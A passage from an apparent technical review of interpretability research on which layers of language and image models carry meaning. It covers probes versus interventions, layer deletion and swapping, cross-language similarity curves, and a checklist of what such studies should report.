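Massive activations at the first token can also produce this drop, so it may have little to do with noise. Six token vectors of equal length, all at right angles, have an entropy of $\log 6 \approx 1.79$, but if the first is 1,000 times as long as the others, the entropy falls below 0.0001. Skean and colleagues have better evidence for the noise explanation. They also measured whether two misspelt versions of a text had similar vectors, which would suggest that a layer had discarded at least one kind of noise. In Pythia-410M, these measures were closely related to task performance.

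If their explanation is right, transfer depth is partly the depth at which unrelated information interferes least. Knowing this depth helps an engineer who wants good vectors, but it doesn't show that the model computes meaning there.

Probes have the same limitation, and their accuracy can overstate or understate how much the information in a layer affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the hidden states of the tokens showing the objects changed the model's answer, although a probe could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could recover the count from those tokens, but replacing their hidden states no longer changed the answer.

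A probe that works equally well at every layer doesn't show where a representation is located. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports probes that were at least 99.9 percent accurate at every layer of two models. Interventions on one of the models, Chameleon-7B, still showed that its layers had different effects. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separates the features a probe uses into those the model also uses and those only the probe uses. Removing the shared features changed the model's output much more often than removing the probe-only features, which mainly disrupted the probe.

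The opposite error is to assume that the model has worked out the answer at the first layer where a probe succeeds. Billa trained a small nonlinear probe on Gemma-2-2B's activations to predict the next item in sequences such as days of the week. The probe was over 90 percent accurate at layer 5, while the logit lens gave no correct answers before layer 18. Billa attributes the gap to nonlinear encoding. But the probe may also have learned during its own training that Thursday follows Wednesday, since layer 5 surely contains the word "Wednesday".

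### Deleting, swapping and skipping layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models generally kept 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy, but changing the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two in Pythia. The middle layers were the most robust, and swapping two of them did less damage than deleting one.

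From these results and others, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Early layers attend mostly to the preceding five tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build features from the context | Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction |
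| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear after about the halfway point |
| Residual sharpening | Remove features that no longer help | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

They warn that the stages overlap and that individual tokens may go through them differently. Semantic features would belong mainly to the second stage, in the early to middle layers.

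The middle layers may do the semantic processing even though deleting one of them reduces performance only slightly. The small drop shows only that the rest of the network can work without that layer. Lad and colleagues suspect that the residual stream lets several layers contribute to the same result, so that no single one is essential. They also tested on a random sample of the Pile, a large text collection, where local cues may be enough to predict many tokens.

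The choice of outcome measure affects the result too. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* also skips layers, but measures how much each skip disturbs what later layers add to the residual stream. By this measure, the middle layers mattered most. The inputs were symbol sequences that follow abstract rules, so the task may explain part of the difference.

Csordás and colleagues used the same kind of measure on Llama 3.1 70B. If layer $\ell$ normally adds $v_\ell$ to the residual stream, and adds $\bar{v}_\ell$ when the model skips an earlier layer, the effect of the skip is

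$$\frac{\lVert v_\ell - \bar{v}_\ell \rVert}{\lVert v_\ell \rVert}.$$

The researchers skipped individual layers and measured how much later layers' contributions changed, taking the largest change over all positions in ten mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the first half changed these contributions a great deal, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. Layers in the second half still mattered for the prediction at the current token, but skipping them only at earlier tokens hardly changed the computation at later tokens. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the next-token prediction.

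This result implies that a study averaging prompt tokens at a relative depth of 0.8 mostly measures hidden states that the model will barely use for any later token. Translations may be very similar at that depth because of what earlier layers computed. The evidence comes from only ten problems, so the experiment is worth repeating on the sentences used for a similarity curve.

Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that models use more layers for harder mathematics problems or for questions that require more steps. Depth in the network therefore may not correspond to depth of understanding, at least within a single pass through the layers.

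Similarity is an unreliable guide to which layers a model can do without, because two layers can produce similar vectors on ordinary text and still perform different functions. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) used two methods to choose layers to remove from Qwen3-8B. One used CKA, a similarity measure, and the other swapped two layers and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Removing layer 7, the CKA choice, raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 9.6 percent. Removing layer 17, the swap choice, raised it by only 2.5 percent. With three layers removed, the increases were 24.3 percent for CKA and 10.2 percent for swapping.

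Intervention curves are also hard to interpret. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) removes part of the weights from nine neighbouring layers of a Llama model. Editing one layer at a time lowered accuracy by 4.9 to 21.2 points, and the drops at neighbouring layers often differed by a factor of two or three. The drop at one layer does not measure how much that layer contributes on its own, because the nine drops add up to 99.5 points, while editing all nine layers together lowered accuracy by only 34.3.

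Deleting a layer removes grammar, word order and everything else the layer contributes along with meaning, so the damage can't show where meaning in particular matters. Replacing only the meaning is a more selective test. Dumas and colleagues averaged a concept's hidden states across several languages and inserted the average into a translation prompt. The model translated the concept better than it did with the hidden states from a single prompt, whereas averaging incompatible representations should have made the translation worse. This is good evidence that the model can use a representation shared between languages, which similarity alone can't establish.

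### Other models, languages and media

Acevedo and colleagues repeated their translation experiment with Llama 3 models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found similarly shaped curves in all three. Larger models matched translations better, mostly in the inner layers, and their best layer came slightly earlier. The far larger DeepSeek-V3 scored better than all three. The pattern is not universal, since paraphrases in Gemma3-12b peaked much earlier than in DeepSeek-V3.

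The curves for Spanish, Dutch, German and French were almost the same as for Italian. The Hungarian curve had the same general shape, but its best layer matched English less well. Hungarian is the only non-Indo-European language of the six and has the least text online. Across a larger set of languages, those with more online text matched English better, though this correlation doesn't show that training data is the cause.

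Around the middle of DeepSeek-V3, English and Italian predicted each other equally well. English was the better predictor at a relative depth of about 0.2 and again, more clearly, in the last quarter of the network. Italian was slightly better in the very first layers, perhaps because of how the tokeniser splits the languages. The asymmetry followed the same pattern for the other languages shown.

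The researchers take the balance in the middle layers as support for a representation largely independent of language. A comparison between models suggests that late asymmetries are not specific to translation. When DeepSeek-V3 and Llama3-8b were given the same English text, they predicted each other equally well up to about the halfway point. After that, DeepSeek-V3 predicted Llama3-8b much better than the reverse. A late-layer score can therefore depend on which representation is used to predict the other.

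Images are a stronger test of whether a middle peak is general. Acevedo and colleagues compared two models on 1,000 pairs of photographs, with each pair showing the same kind of object. ImageGPT predicts an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text. Its Information Imbalance was lowest, at about 0.65, at a relative depth of 42 percent, and rose to 0.85 at the last layer. DINOv2 learns to give matching representations to different versions of the same picture. Its score improved all the way to the last layer, where it reached about 0.35. ImageGPT best matched DeepSeek-V3's vectors for captions at a depth of about 40 percent, and DINOv2 did so at its last layer, nearly the same depths as for the photograph pairs.

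These results suggest that the training objective determines where the peak falls. A model that must output the next piece of an image needs low-level detail in its last layers, while DINOv2 is trained to produce a useful representation at its last layer. The two models also differ in other ways, such as how they process the image, but Skean and colleagues found the same contrast in a different set of models. Four image models that don't predict patches in sequence did best at the last layer, while AIM, which does, did best at an intermediate one.

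Sequential prediction can't fully explain the peak, because BERT fills in missing words using context from both sides, and its intermediate layers still outperformed its last layer in the tests by Skean and colleagues. BEiT, one of the four image models, learns by filling in missing patches but did best at its last layer. The peak may depend on how much detail the last layer must carry about individual words or patches.

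The peak also moved to late layers when Qwen3-14B generated text instead of processing a prompt, so a curve measured on prompts doesn't show where meaning is easiest to read during generation.

### What a study needs to report

Readers can check a claim about semantic depth only if they know which of the four quantities the study measured and how. A study should report:

- **Inputs.** How the researchers matched the pairs, what else the pairs share, and the length of the texts.
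- **Tokens.** The exact prompt, the positions used, the pooling rule, whether the first token and final punctuation are included, and whether the model read or wrote the text. At least one other pooling rule should appear for comparison.
- **Layers.** The number of layers, whether layer 0 is the embedding, and whether the software normalises the last hidden state.
- **Scores.** The value at every layer, with its uncertainty and a shuffled baseline. For neighbour-based scores, this includes the number of items and neighbours, and for asymmetric ones, both directions.
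- **Choice of layer.** The range of depths tested, and whether the researchers chose the best layer on separate data.
- **Interventions.** What the researchers changed, at which positions and by how much, the effect of an equally large random change, and the behaviour they measured.
- **Models.** Their size, family and training objective, including those where the result did not hold.

A claim about semantic depth should match what was measured. The translation experiment supports the claim that, in DeepSeek-V3, vectors averaged over the last 20 tokens of English and Italian sentences predict each other best in the central layers. To support the claim that the model computes meaning in those layers, a study would also have to change the shared part of the vectors there and show that the output's meaning changes while its grammar and language stay the same.
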